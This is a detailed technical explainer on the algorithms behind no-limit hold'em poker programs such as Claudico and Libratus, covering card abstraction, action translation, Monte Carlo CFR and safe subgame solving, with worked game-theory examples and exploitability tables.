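Two flops are close if they produce a similar mix of strong and weak hands, regardless of which private cards make those hands. After grouping the flops, the algorithm sorted the hands separately within each of the 60 groups, for the flop, the turn and the river.

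The team divided the flops into 60 groups to suit its supercomputer, which was made of separate units called blades. A processor could reach memory on its own blade seven times faster than memory on another, so each blade took one group of flops and handled all the computation past the preflop for that group.

The strongest programs also used abstractions with imperfect recall, which drop distinctions made earlier in the hand. Suppose a player holds the king of hearts with either the three or the four of clubs, and the flop is a king, a jack and a nine. Before the flop, the best abstractions treat these two hands separately. An abstraction with perfect recall would have to keep them separate on the flop too, although the smaller card is now extremely unlikely to matter. Dropping the distinction lets the abstraction use more of its groups to separate hands by the current state of the cards.

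CFR has no general guarantee in games with imperfect recall, and such games may not have an equilibrium in strategies that choose separately at each information set. Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* also describes a practical problem, which is that different situations share a single strategy even when they call for different play. Even so, Brown and colleagues report that programs with imperfect recall have consistently outperformed programs with perfect recall.

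### Action translation

A program that has solved an abstraction with bets of 1 pot and 2 pots has no stored response to a bet of 1.5 pots. It needs action translation: choosing a nearby size from the abstraction and responding as if the opponent had bet that amount.

Always choosing the nearest size is easy to exploit. In the bluffing example, with a pot of 1, suppose the bettor may bet anything up to 2. The caller should call half the time against a bet of 1 and a third of the time against a bet of 2. At equilibrium the bettor bets 2 and earns 5/6 on average, or about 0.83. If the caller rounds to the nearest size, however, the bettor can do this:

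- With unbeatable cards, bet 1.49. The caller treats this as 1 and calls half the time, so the bettor earns $1+\tfrac12(1.49)=1.745$.
- With worthless cards, bet 1.51. The caller treats this as 2 and calls only a third of the time, so the bluff earns $\tfrac23-\tfrac13(1.51)\approx0.163$.

The average is about 0.95, well above the equilibrium value. The caller does not notice that the two bets come from completely different cards.

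Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (2009), proposed a probabilistic translation instead, so that there is no single point at which the response suddenly changes. For the bluffing example it is possible to work out exactly what the probabilities should be. Let $x$ be the actual bet as a fraction of the pot, and let $A$ and $B$ be the nearest smaller and larger sizes in the abstraction. The correct calling frequency against $x$ is $1/(1+x)$. If the caller treats $x$ as $A$ with probability $f(x)$ and as $B$ otherwise, the overall calling frequency is right when

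$$\frac{f(x)}{1+A}+\frac{1-f(x)}{1+B}=\frac{1}{1+x}.$$

Solving for $f(x)$ gives

$$f(x)=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}.$$

This is the pseudo-harmonic mapping, in the form that Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, gives for the mapping he and Sandholm had introduced two years earlier. For a bet of 1.5 pots between sizes of 1 and 2,

$$f(1.5)=\frac{(2-1.5)(1+1)}{(2-1)(1+1.5)}=0.4.$$

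The program treats a bet of 1.5 pots as 1 pot with probability 0.4 and as 2 pots with probability 0.6. It then calls with probability $0.4\times\tfrac12+0.6\times\tfrac13=0.4$, which is the correct frequency of $1/2.5$. Although 1.5 is halfway between the two sizes, the program is more likely to choose the larger one. The two sizes are equally likely when the bet is 1.4 pots.

The trick with 1.49 and 1.51 now gains nothing. A bluff earns zero on average at every size, and unbeatable cards earn the most with a bet of 2. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that earlier mappings were highly exploitable and that theirs was much less so. Against the programs entered in the 2012 competition, their mapping did about as well as the earlier ones.

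The formula is exact in the bluffing example because the hand ends when the caller calls or folds. In hold'em, a call on the flop leads to two more rounds of betting. In those rounds, the program uses a stored strategy for a pot of the wrong size.

### Three programs from Carnegie Mellon

Tartanian7 won the 2014 program competition and beat every opponent by a statistically significant margin. There was no competition in 2015. Instead, Sandholm organised the first match between professionals and a no-limit program, Claudico, at a casino in Pittsburgh from April 24 to May 8. Claudico was an improved version of Tartanian7. Its solver ran for several months on 961 processor cores to solve an abstraction of about $10^{14}$ states.

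Its opponents were Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, all among the best specialists in the game. Each played 20,000 hands, in duplicate pairs like those in the Polaris matches. Claudico's name is Latin for "I limp". In poker, limping means just calling at the dealer's first decision, which many experts consider a beginner's mistake. Cepheus hardly ever limps in limit, but Claudico did it with close to 10% of its hands and, by the professionals' analysis, seems to have profited from it. Claudico also made bets of unusual sizes, such as a tenth of the pot in some situations and all 20,000 chips into a pot of 500 in others.

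The professionals won 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands, or 91.6 mbb/g. Crowe (2015), in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*, reports that Li won 529,033, Polk 213,671 and Kim 70,491, while Les lost 80,482. Kim and Li played the same cards from opposite sides, as did Polk and Les, so each pair's total is more informative than the individual results. Kim and Li together won about 150 mbb/g, and Polk and Les about 33.

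Accounts differ on whether this was a defeat or a draw. Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* reported a "statistical draw". Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, called it a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, puts the result at the very edge of statistical significance.

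These accounts give the same numbers. If the test was two-sided, Ganzfried's two significance levels imply a standard error of around 50 mbb/g and a 95% interval for the professionals' true advantage that runs from slightly below zero to about 190 mbb/g. That is hard to call a draw, because the interval barely includes zero and its centre is almost twice the 50 mbb/g that professionals consider a sizable margin. Still, Claudico was not outclassed, since leading human specialists had lost to two of these professionals by more. Kim had recently beaten one by 139 mbb/g over 15,000 hands, and Polk had beaten one by 247 mbb/g.

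Action translation caused some of Claudico's worst mistakes. In one hand, it held an ace and a four of the same suit, put about half its stack into the pot before the flop, and then folded. Calling required about a 25% chance of winning to be profitable, and Claudico had about 33% against the opponent's pair of nines. It had earlier treated a raise as smaller than it was, so it looked up the strategy for a situation in which it had put in only about 7,000 chips instead of nearly 10,000.

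In another hand, an opponent's raise on the flop was slightly below the smallest raise in the abstraction. The mapping treated such a raise as a call about 3% of the time, and it did so here. On the turn Claudico folded a strong hand after putting in about three quarters of its stack. Ganzfried reviewed both hands with Polk, who agreed that the plays would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size assumed in the stored strategy.

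Each of these mistakes is rare, but an opponent who knows about them can try to cause them. Polk considered them Claudico's biggest weakness. A better formula would not have removed the problem, because an abstraction can include only a limited number of bet sizes and there will always be gaps between them. Some University of Alberta programs tried to correct the pot with an unusual bet, but it was one they would otherwise have avoided. On the river, Claudico computed a new strategy during the hand using the actual pot size, which Polk thought was the strongest part of its play. It made no such correction in the earlier rounds.

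Card abstraction also caused trouble. With three spades on the table, Claudico once bluffed about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 without holding a spade. Holding a spade makes it less likely that the opponent has a flush and can call the bluff. But the river computation grouped hands by their chance of winning, so it put worthless hands with and without a spade in the same group. Partway through the match, the team stopped Claudico from making these very large bets. Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the professionals' analysis, the bets had been profitable.

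Baby Tartanian8, Carnegie Mellon's next program, won the 2016 competition. It beat Slumbot by 12 ± 10 mbb/g and Act1 by 24 ± 20. It used the same combination of card abstraction, a short list of bets and action translation. To fit the competition's disk limit, its designers used purification, which keeps only the most probable action at each information set.

A solver that stops early leaves small probabilities on bad actions, so designers often set the smallest probabilities to zero before play. Purification is an extreme form of this adjustment. Brown and Sandholm find that the adjustment improves results against opponents who do not adapt, but makes a program more predictable and therefore more exploitable. However, Ganzfried cites a limit program that became less exploitable with some rounding of this kind.

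### How exploitable these programs were

Nobody knew how far any of these programs was from equilibrium, because the best-response computation that took a day in limit hold'em is impossible in no-limit. Johanson had suggested studying abstraction in a much smaller no-limit game, with 20 cards and two betting rounds, where a computer could measure exploitability exactly. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to test the programs in the full game.

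Their method, local best response, is a player that knows the program's probabilities but not its private cards. It keeps a probability for each pair of private cards that the program might hold. At first all pairs that do not conflict with its own cards are equally likely. When the program takes an action $a$, the player multiplies the probability of each pair $h$ by the chance that the program would have taken that action with it,

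$$\pi(h)\leftarrow\pi(h)\,\sigma(h,a),$$

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

To choose its own action, the player pretends that nobody will bet again after this decision. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the amount needed to call and $w$ the chance of winning against the program's possible cards. Folding is worth zero and calling is worth $wP-(1-w)c$. A raise of $b$ is worth

$$qP+(1-q)\big[w'(P+b)-(1-w')(c+b)\big],$$

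where $q$ is the probability that the program folds and $w'$ is the chance of winning against the hands with which it does not fold. The player takes whichever action has the highest value.

Suppose the pot is 1,000, there is no bet to call, and the player has a 30% chance of winning. A check is worth 300. If the program would fold to a bet of 1,000 with probability 0.6, and the player would win 20% of the time against the hands that call, the bet is worth $600+0.4\,(0.2\times2000-0.8\times1000)=440$, so the player bets.

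The player looks only one action ahead, so it misses many better plans. But because it follows the rules of poker, it can never win more on average than a true best response, which makes its average winnings a lower bound on exploitability. Lisý and Bowling checked this on a program that always calls. A best response would win about 50 big blinds a hand from it. The local player won 34 when free to bet from the start, and 49 when it had to wait until the turn.

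They then tested two University of Alberta entries from earlier competitions, the programs that placed second and third in 2016, and a program of a different type that used no card abstraction. In the last two columns below, the local player only checked or called until the turn. The 56 bet sizes ranged from a twentieth of the pot to all-in.

| Program | Local player may only fold or call (mbb/g) | May also bet the pot or all-in (mbb/g) | May use 56 bet sizes (mbb/g) |
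|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 ± 68 | 4,040 ± 147 | 5,062 ± 152 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 ± 56 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,675 ± 152 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 ± 50 | 4,020 ± 115 | 3,763 ± 104 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 ± 47 | 2,597 ± 140 | 3,302 ± 122 |
| No card abstraction | −424 ± 37 | −536 ± 87 | 2,403 ± 87 |

Each of the four competition programs lost more than 3,000 mbb/g in at least one version of the test, which is more than four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Even an opponent who never bet could win at least 400 mbb/g from any of them.

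Most of the loss must have come from card abstraction, which treats different cards alike. Hyperborean 2014 lost 4,789 mbb/g to a local player who used only bets from Hyperborean's own abstraction, about as much as it lost when the player could use all 56 bet sizes. It never had to translate those bets, and programs of this kind usually solve their abstractions accurately, so translation and solving errors probably explain little of the loss.

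But removing card abstraction was not enough to prevent large losses. The last program in the table could distinguish every hand, but to keep the computation manageable it had only one bet size besides all-in and played with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200. Its exploitability was 90 mbb/g against opponents who used only its own bet sizes. When opponents could use other sizes, this rose to about 2,400 mbb/g if the program rounded their bets to the nearest size it had, and to about 2,000 if it translated them at random.

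Lisý and Bowling did not test Baby Tartanian8, because its designers could not provide it in time. They expected it to be highly exploitable because of the purification.

As in limit hold'em, these figures are much larger than any of the match results, because the local player knows the program's strategy. The test shows that these programs were not close to equilibrium. Their designers had computed near-equilibrium strategies for the abstractions, but the guarantee that comes with an equilibrium did not hold in the real game.

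### The Libratus blueprint

Libratus also started from an abstraction. Brown and Sandholm call its solution the blueprint, and it was the most elaborate strategy of this kind. Brown and Sandholm, in *Libratus*, put the size of the abstraction at about $10^{12}$ decision points. Its detail is very uneven:

| Round | Distinct situations | Groups in the blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Preflop | 169 | no grouping |
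| Flop | 1.3 million | no grouping |
| Turn | 55 million | 2.5 million |
| River | 2.4 billion | 1.25 million |

A situation is a combination of one player's private cards and the public cards, and combinations that differ only in their suits count once. An average group contains 22 situations on the turn and about 1,900 on the river. Such coarse groups would seriously weaken a program that played from them, but Libratus never took its actions on the turn or river from the blueprint. On those rounds, it used the blueprint only to estimate each hand's expected winnings.

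The betting was also most detailed in the first two rounds. Brown and Sandholm took most of the bet sizes from those the best earlier programs had used most often. For some early decisions, an algorithm adjusted the sizes until no small change would improve them.

To solve the abstraction, they used Monte Carlo CFR, a version of CFR that samples a small part of the game on each iteration. Marc Lanctot and three colleagues introduced it in 2009. Each iteration begins with a random deal and improves the strategy of one player, called the traverser. The players switch roles after each hand. On the opponent's turn, the algorithm picks one action at random according to the opponent's current probabilities. On the traverser's turn, it tries every action in the abstraction and follows each one to the end of the hand.

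The results then pass back up. Take the earlier information set with regret totals of +3 for calling, +1 for raising and −2 for folding, so that the current probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Suppose that on this deal, calling ends up winning 3 big blinds, raising loses 2 and folding loses 1. The current mix is worth

$$\tfrac34(3)+\tfrac14(-2)+0(-1)=1.75.$$

Subtracting 1.75 from each result gives regrets of +1.25, −3.75 and −2.75. The new totals are +4.25 for calling, −2.75 for raising and −4.75 for folding, so the next time the algorithm reaches this information set it will always call. The algorithm then passes the value of 1.75 back to the traverser's previous decision and repeats the calculation there.

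One deal is very weak evidence about whether to raise, so many of these changes will be wrong. Over many deals the errors cancel, and with high probability the average strategy improves as it does in ordinary CFR, though imperfect recall weakens this guarantee here too.

Brown and Sandholm's improvement was to stop spending time on actions that had already done very badly. In about the second half of the run, the algorithm sometimes skipped a traverser's action if its regret total $R$ was below a negative threshold $C$. The probability of exploring such an action was

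$$\frac{K}{K+C-R},$$

where $K$ is a positive constant. For illustration, let $K=100$ and $C=-100$. An action with a total of −100 is always explored, one with −400 a quarter of the time, and one with −1,000 a tenth of the time. A minimum probability ensured that the algorithm never gave up on an action altogether.

Skipping made the algorithm about three times faster, which let the team solve a larger abstraction. It also reduced the harm from imperfect recall. When many situations share one strategy, even those that arise only after a terrible mistake affect it. If the algorithm rarely explores the mistake, the shared strategy depends more on the situations that occur in real play.

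Libratus used CFR+ only for the smaller games it solved during play, where a precise solution mattered more. Some accounts mistakenly name CFR+ as the algorithm behind the blueprint.

In *Claudico*, Brown and Sandholm (2015) report a total of over one million core hours of computing for the program. Their main article on Libratus credits the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center with providing computing resources but gives no total for the blueprint.

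In the first two rounds, Libratus usually played straight from the blueprint. It still rounded the opponent's bets, but the gaps between bet sizes were small, and the team added more sizes overnight during the match. The blueprint was no better than Baby Tartanian8 when it played all four rounds by itself.

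## Recomputing the rest of a hand during play: why it is risky and how Libratus limited the risk

The blueprint alone was no stronger than an earlier program, so most of Libratus's strength had to come from what it computed during the hand, starting on the turn. By then both players know four public cards and all the betting so far, which leaves only one of an enormous number of subgames. A computer can solve that subgame treating every pair of private cards separately, without the blueprint's coarse groups.

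Chess programs do all their computation during play and can ignore everything except the current position, because the best move depends only on what can happen from there. Researchers solved checkers by dividing it into smaller games. Solving parts of the game separately like this doesn't work in poker, and Brown and Sandholm use a small game called Coin Toss to show why.

### Coin Toss

A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only its owner sees the result. The owner can either sell the coin or play. Selling earns the owner 0.50 if the coin landed heads and loses 0.50 if it landed tails. If the owner plays, an opponent guesses how the coin landed, and the owner loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. The subgame is the opponent's decision after the owner chooses to play.

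Suppose the guesser says heads with probability $h$. Playing is then worth $1-2h$ to the owner when the coin shows heads and $2h-1$ when it shows tails. An owner who knows $h$ picks the better option each time and earns, on average,

$$V(h)=\tfrac12\max(0.5,\,1-2h)+\tfrac12\max(-0.5,\,2h-1)=\left|h-\tfrac14\right|.$$

So the guesser should say heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time, which limits the owner to an average of zero. No guesser can do better, because the owner can average zero by always selling. A guesser who always says heads can lose an average of 0.75, and one who always says tails can lose 0.25.

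If the sale values are swapped, so that heads loses 0.50 and tails earns 0.50, the same calculation gives $|h-\tfrac34|$, and the guesser should say heads three quarters of the time. The old solution now concedes 0.50, even though the guesses and their payoffs within the subgame are the same as before. To guess well, the guesser has to know what the owner could have earned by selling.

In poker, playing is like betting, and the sale value is like what the opponent could have earned with the same cards by acting differently. A program that faces the bet has to account for those alternatives, even though the hand can no longer reach them.

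To compare methods of subgame solving, Brown and Sandholm give both players a deliberately poor blueprint. They also let the guesser forfeit, which gives the owner 1 and is never a good move. In the blueprint, the owner plays three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The guesser says heads half the time, says tails a quarter of the time and forfeits a quarter of the time. Against this guesser, playing is worth 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails. The owner's best response is to sell heads and play tails, for an average of 0.50. Optimal guessing would hold the owner to an average of 0, so the guesser's blueprint is exploitable by 0.50.

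### Unsafe solving: assuming that the opponent followed the blueprint

The simplest way to improve the guesser's strategy is to assume that the owner has followed the blueprint so far. The owner plays with heads $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34=\tfrac38$ of the time and with tails $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$ of the time, so after "Play" the chance of heads is

$$\frac{3/8}{3/8+1/4}=0.6.$$

If that assumption is right, the best guess is always heads. But an owner who expects this can sell when the coin lands heads and play when it lands tails, which earns 0.75 on average. The recomputed strategy is therefore more exploitable than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe subgame solving, and they note that all earlier programs that solved subgames during play made the same assumption about the opponent.

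The problem would remain even with a better blueprint. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with one player choosing first, in secret. At equilibrium, the first player picks each option a third of the time. If the second player assumes this mix and solves only their own decision, rock, paper and scissors are each worth zero, so a solver may return "always rock". Against that strategy, the first player's paper is worth 1, rock 0 and scissors −1. These values still average zero over the assumed mix, but the first player can switch to playing paper every time.

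Unsafe solving therefore treats how often the opponent reaches the subgame with each kind of hand as fixed, even though the opponent can change it. The program knows how often its own strategy reaches the subgame with each hand, but a safe method needs different information about the opponent.

### Re-solving: letting the opponent opt out

Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling introduced the first safe method, re-solving, in 2014. They developed it for CFR-D, which saves memory by solving a game in parts. CFR-D kept the strategy for the early part of the game but only the opponent's values at the start of each subgame. When play reached a subgame, re-solving could rebuild the missing strategy. Its original purpose was to save memory, and any improvement in the strategy was incidental.

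In poker it works as follows:

1. Take the subgame and add a new decision for the opponent at the start.
2. Deal the opponent a random pair of private cards, and deal the program a pair according to how often its own strategy would have brought it here with those cards.
3. Let the opponent either enter the subgame or take a fixed alternative payoff, which is what those cards would earn with perfect play against the blueprint.
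4. Solve this enlarged game, for example with CFR+, and keep only the program's half of the solution.

The opponent can always take the alternative payoff, so they never do worse than they would against the blueprint. The program can hold them to that amount by playing the blueprint. In any solution, therefore, no pair of private cards earns the opponent more than it did before, regardless of how often they reach this point with each pair.

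In Coin Toss, the alternative payoffs are 0 for heads and 0.50 for tails. If the guesser always said heads, the owner would opt out with heads and enter with tails, where playing would be worth 1. The guesser must say heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time to prevent any such gain. The blueprint meets both conditions, even with its pointless forfeits. So does saying heads and tails equally often, which concedes only 0.25. Re-solving may return either this solution or the unchanged blueprint, because in both cases the owner can do no better than opt out.

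*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) found that these enlarged games, known as gadget games, often have infinitely many equilibria, which look equivalent there but differ greatly in how exploitable they are in the full game. The paper recommends choosing a sequential equilibrium, a stricter kind that requires sensible play even at decisions the solution never reaches. Across several benchmark games, which did not include Texas hold'em, this choice did at least as well as both unsafe solving and an ordinary equilibrium of the gadget game. The basic construction is still in use, for instance in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026).

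### Maxmargin: making every hand worse off

Moravčík, Schmid and three colleagues proposed a remedy called Maxmargin in 2016. The margin of a hand is the amount by which the new strategy lowers that hand's value to the opponent, compared with the blueprint. Maxmargin makes the smallest margin as large as possible, whereas re-solving only prevents negative margins.

Forfeiting never helps, so the guesser in Coin Toss only has to choose $h$. The margins are $0-(1-2h)=2h-1$ for heads and $0.5-(2h-1)=1.5-2h$ for tails. The smaller margin is largest when the two are equal, at $h=\tfrac58$, where both are 0.25. The owner then sells heads for 0.50 and plays tails for 0.25, an average of 0.375.

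Maxmargin also guarantees that exploitability falls by at least $\pi M$ if an opponent who plays a best response to the new strategy sometimes enters the subgame with a hand that has margin $M$. Here $\pi$ is the probability of reaching the subgame with that hand if the opponent tries to. In Coin Toss, tails comes up half the time and has a margin of 0.25, which guarantees a fall of at least 0.125, exactly the difference between 0.50 and 0.375.

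The guesser is still far from the optimum. Maxmargin lowers the value of playing heads from 0 to −0.25, but the owner would sell heads for 0.50 either way. The guesser would do better to lower the value of playing tails instead.

### Reach solving: counting what the opponent gave up

Brown and Sandholm's improvement, reach subgame solving, accounts for such mistakes. An owner who plays heads against the blueprint gives up a sale worth 0.50 for an option worth 0. Brown and Sandholm call this difference of 0.50 a gift. The guesser can let the value of playing heads rise by up to that amount without giving the owner a reason to play it, so reach solving adds the gift to the alternative payoff for heads. There is no gift for tails, because playing tails was already the owner's better option.

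The optimal strategy, guessing heads a quarter of the time, is now allowed. Playing is worth $1-2(\tfrac14)=0.50$ with heads and $2(\tfrac14)-1=-0.50$ with tails, the same as selling in both cases, so the owner averages zero. Brown and Sandholm present this as the improvement that reach solving makes possible, although their paper swaps the two probabilities. Guessing heads three quarters of the time would lose an average of $|\tfrac34-\tfrac14|=0.50$, no better than the blueprint.

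However, the gift does not identify the optimal strategy. If the guesser combines it with the Maxmargin rule, the margins become $2h-0.5$ and $1.5-2h$, which are equal at $h=\tfrac12$. The guesser then concedes 0.25, which is better than 0.375 but still not optimal.

| Guesser's strategy | Heads | Tails | Forfeit | Owner's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
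| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Re-solving | at least 1/2 | at least 1/4 | at most 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Maxmargin with gifts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Optimal, permitted by reach solving | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

A player should fold many poker hands before reaching the later subgames. For example, the two of spades with the seven of hearts is considered the worst starting hand in heads-up no-limit, and a player should fold it immediately. Earlier safe methods still guarded against an opponent holding it in every later subgame. Libratus could let an opponent earn a little more with such a hand, as long as playing on to the subgame with it remained a mistake, and concentrate on the hands the opponent was likely to have.

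Gifts are harder to use safely when there are several subgames. Suppose a public coin flip after "Play" leads to one of two identical subgames, and the blueprint has the guesser say heads and tails equally often in both. Playing heads is worth 0 and selling it is worth 0.50, so the gift is again 0.50. If the guesser recomputes only one subgame, it can safely let playing heads be worth 1 there, because the owner reaches that subgame only half the time and still averages 0.50. If the guesser allows this in both subgames, playing heads is always worth 1, and the owner can play heads and sell tails for an average of 0.25. The guesser therefore has to divide the gift, so that playing heads is worth no more than 0.50 in each subgame.

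A program that solves whichever subgame it reaches plays the same strategy as one that solved both subgames separately before the game. Any guarantee about exploitability must therefore hold for that whole strategy, even though only one of the two subgames comes up in any given round.

A gift can also be smaller than it looked. If selling the coin led to another subgame, the program would recompute that one too, and might reduce the value of selling heads from 0.50 to 0.25. In their experiments, Brown and Sandholm counted only alternatives that end the hand at once, such as folding, because later computation can't change the value of those alternatives.

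### Estimated values and the 2D theorem

Safe methods had existed for three years when Libratus played its match, but poker programs did not use them. In direct play, these methods did substantially worse than unsafe solving. Brown and Sandholm traced this to the alternative payoffs, which were set too cautiously.

In re-solving and Maxmargin, these payoffs are what a perfect opponent could win from the blueprint in the subgame. If the blueprint plays the subgame badly, they are far too high. In Coin Toss, the blueprint lets the owner earn 0.50 by playing tails, although correct guessing would limit the owner to −0.50. A solver that starts from 0.50 therefore defends too little against tails.

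Suppose instead that the guesser knew what playing is worth to the owner against the best possible guesser, which is 0.50 with heads and −0.50 with tails. With these as the alternative payoffs, heads must earn no more than 0.50, which requires $h$ to be at least a quarter, and tails must earn no more than −0.50, which requires $h$ to be at most a quarter. Even plain re-solving then has only one solution, a quarter, which is optimal. The guesser can therefore find the best strategy from these two values without knowing it in advance.

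A poker program doesn't know these values exactly, but it can estimate them from the blueprint. The estimate for each hand is what the opponent would earn with it by playing as well as possible inside the abstraction. Brown and Sandholm proved a limit on the damage that errors in the estimates can do. Let $\sigma^*$ be the least exploitable strategy that the program could get by changing its play only in the subgames, and let $D$ be the largest error in any estimate of what a hand earns against $\sigma^*$. Then Maxmargin with estimated values produces a strategy $\sigma'$ with

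$$exp(\sigma')\le exp(\sigma^*)+2D.$$

The factor of 2 comes from using the error bound $D$ twice. Let $w$ be the true value of a hand against $\sigma^*$, and let $e$ be the estimate of that value, which is off by at most $D$. If the program played $\sigma^*$, every hand's margin would be $e-w$, which is at least $-D$. Maxmargin finds the strategy with the largest minimum margin, so its margins are also at least $-D$, and no hand earns more than $e+D$. Since $e$ is at most $w+D$, no hand earns more than $w+2D$. Earlier in the game, the opponent's values are averages of these values or the best of several, so they also increase by at most $2D$.

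For example, suppose the estimates in Coin Toss are 0.40 for heads and −0.40 for tails, so each is off by 0.10. Maxmargin then gives $h=0.30$ and concedes 0.05, which is within the theorem's bound of 0.20.

Unlike the older methods, this approach can do worse than the blueprint if its estimates are bad. The theorem compares the result with $\sigma^*$ rather than with a true equilibrium, so any mistakes in the preflop and flop strategy remain. The theorem shows that good estimates lead to a good strategy, but nobody can compute $D$ in full no-limit hold'em, so experiments are needed to judge whether the estimates are good.

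The best evidence that an abstraction's value estimates can be good comes from no-limit flop hold'em, a shortened game with only the preflop and the flop. It is small enough to solve, and with perfect play one of the two seats wins about 37 mbb/g. Brown and Sandholm also solved an abstraction only 0.02% of the size of this game. The resulting strategies did poorly against a perfect opponent. The one for the losing seat lost 112 mbb/g instead of 37, and the one for the winning seat lost 21 instead of winning 37. Yet the value computed from the abstraction was 35 mbb/g, only 2 below the true value. This is probably because a coarse abstraction handicaps both players in similar ways, so many of their errors cancel when the two strategies play each other, but not when one of them plays a perfect opponent.

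Even good estimates are not exact, and a solver can rely on them too heavily. Suppose the estimates for two of the opponent's hands are 1 and 10, and the program can choose between a strategy that holds these hands to 0.99 and 9.99 and one that holds them to 1.01 and 0. The methods described so far would all choose the first, because the second lets one hand exceed its estimate by 0.01. But if the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that, the second strategy is much better. Brown and Sandholm therefore replace each alternative payoff with a random amount centred on the estimate, which the opponent sees and the program does not, so that a tiny excess over one estimate counts very little against a strategy.

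### How exploitable the results were

Brown and Sandholm measured all these methods in flop hold'em and in turn hold'em, which stops after the turn. The blueprint contained all of the few bet sizes players could use, so the only errors came from card abstraction. In the flop games, the blueprint sorted 1,286,792 distinct situations into as few as 200 groups or as many as 30,000. The program then solved the subgame once, as soon as the last public cards appeared, and treated every hand separately.

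The table gives exploitability in mbb/g. The number of groups in the blueprint is in brackets.

| Method | Small flop game (30,000) | Large flop game (200) | Large flop game (2,000) | Large flop game (30,000) | Turn game (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 9.1 | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 0.6 | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving | 5.4 | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
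| Maxmargin | 4.3 | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Maxmargin with gifts | 4.1 | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Re-solving with estimates | 2.4 | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| The same with random payoffs | 3.4 | 49.6 | 39.0 | 10.5 | 74.4 |
| The same with random payoffs and gifts | 2.3 | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Brown and Sandholm's main article on Libratus gives figures ten times larger for the small flop game, including 91.3 for the blueprint. The decimal point is probably misplaced, because a blueprint with only 200 groups scored 88.7 in the same game and more groups should help.

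Unsafe solving did very well in four of the five columns. In the small flop game it beat every safe method by a wide margin. But in the large flop game with the most detailed blueprint, it raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb/g. A designer could not have predicted this from the blueprint, which was by far the best of the three for that game. A designer who had tested only the two coarser blueprints would have concluded that unsafe solving was reliable.

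Re-solving and Maxmargin improved on the blueprint every time, as they must, but the gains were modest. Estimated values made the largest difference. Combined with random payoffs and gifts, they cut exploitability by at least three quarters in every column. But in the large flop game with 30,000 groups, estimates alone did worse than plain re-solving, a problem that adding random payoffs corrected. In the small game, adding random payoffs slightly increased exploitability.

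The theorem assumes Maxmargin, but Brown and Sandholm report that re-solving does far better with estimates in practice. They suggest that Maxmargin is more prone to overfitting to errors in the estimates.

Gifts alone helped very little, because the program had to share each one among 1,755 possible flops, including many where it was no help. When Brown and Sandholm multiplied the gifts by 1,755, which weakens the guarantee, exploitability in the large flop game with 30,000 groups fell from 18.8 to 16.4. The multiplier can also be too large. In one test the best multiplier was about 1,000, and a multiplier of 100,000 gave worse results than Maxmargin without any gifts.

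Unsafe solving did much worse in a test in full no-limit hold'em. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid describes using three methods to recompute about 2,000 river subgames for Nyx, which had finished second in one event of the 2014 program competition. With a big blind of 100 chips, the average smallest margin was 101 chips for Maxmargin, 9 for re-solving and −519 for unsafe solving, so in a typical subgame unsafe solving let at least one hand gain more than five big blinds.

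These results are compatible because the margin test and exploitability count different gains. The margin test measures only the hand that gains most, even if an opponent would have to make a large mistake to reach the river with it. Such a gain doesn't help the opponent, just as a higher payoff for playing heads doesn't help an owner who would still rather sell. Exploitability counts only gains that an opponent can use, and by that measure unsafe solving often does well. But a program cannot compute exploitability in full hold'em, so it cannot check whether unsafe solving has done well in a particular case.

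### What Libratus did on the turn

Libratus nevertheless used unsafe solving when a hand first reached the turn. It used safe solving, with estimates and gifts, for everything it recomputed later in the hand. Brown and Sandholm say they used unsafe solving because it performs well in some situations despite its lack of guarantees, and because it requires less stored information.

To solve a turn subgame unsafely, Libratus needed only the blueprint's probabilities for the first two rounds, from which it could work out how likely each player was to hold each pair of private cards. Safe solving would also have needed a stored value for each of the opponent's hands at the start of every turn subgame, which would have made the blueprint about 50 times larger. After Libratus first solved a subgame on the turn, the solution provided such values for the rest of the hand.

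The experiment closest to this use was on turn hold'em, where the program also solved the game on reaching the turn. With 20,000 groups, unsafe solving left an exploitability of 79 mbb/g, against 73 for the best safe combination. With 2,000 groups, the two were nearly equal, at 86. This suggests that the shortcut added little exploitability, although turn hold'em has no river and allows only two bet sizes.

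The 2D theorem does not cover that first step. An opponent who knew the blueprint could have bet differently before the flop and on the flop, and so reached the turn with a mix of hands that Libratus did not expect. The professionals had no copy of the blueprint and would have had to discover such a weakness from the hands they played. Still, an equilibrium strategy would have been protected even against an opponent who knew it completely, and Libratus lacked that protection for its first decision on the turn.

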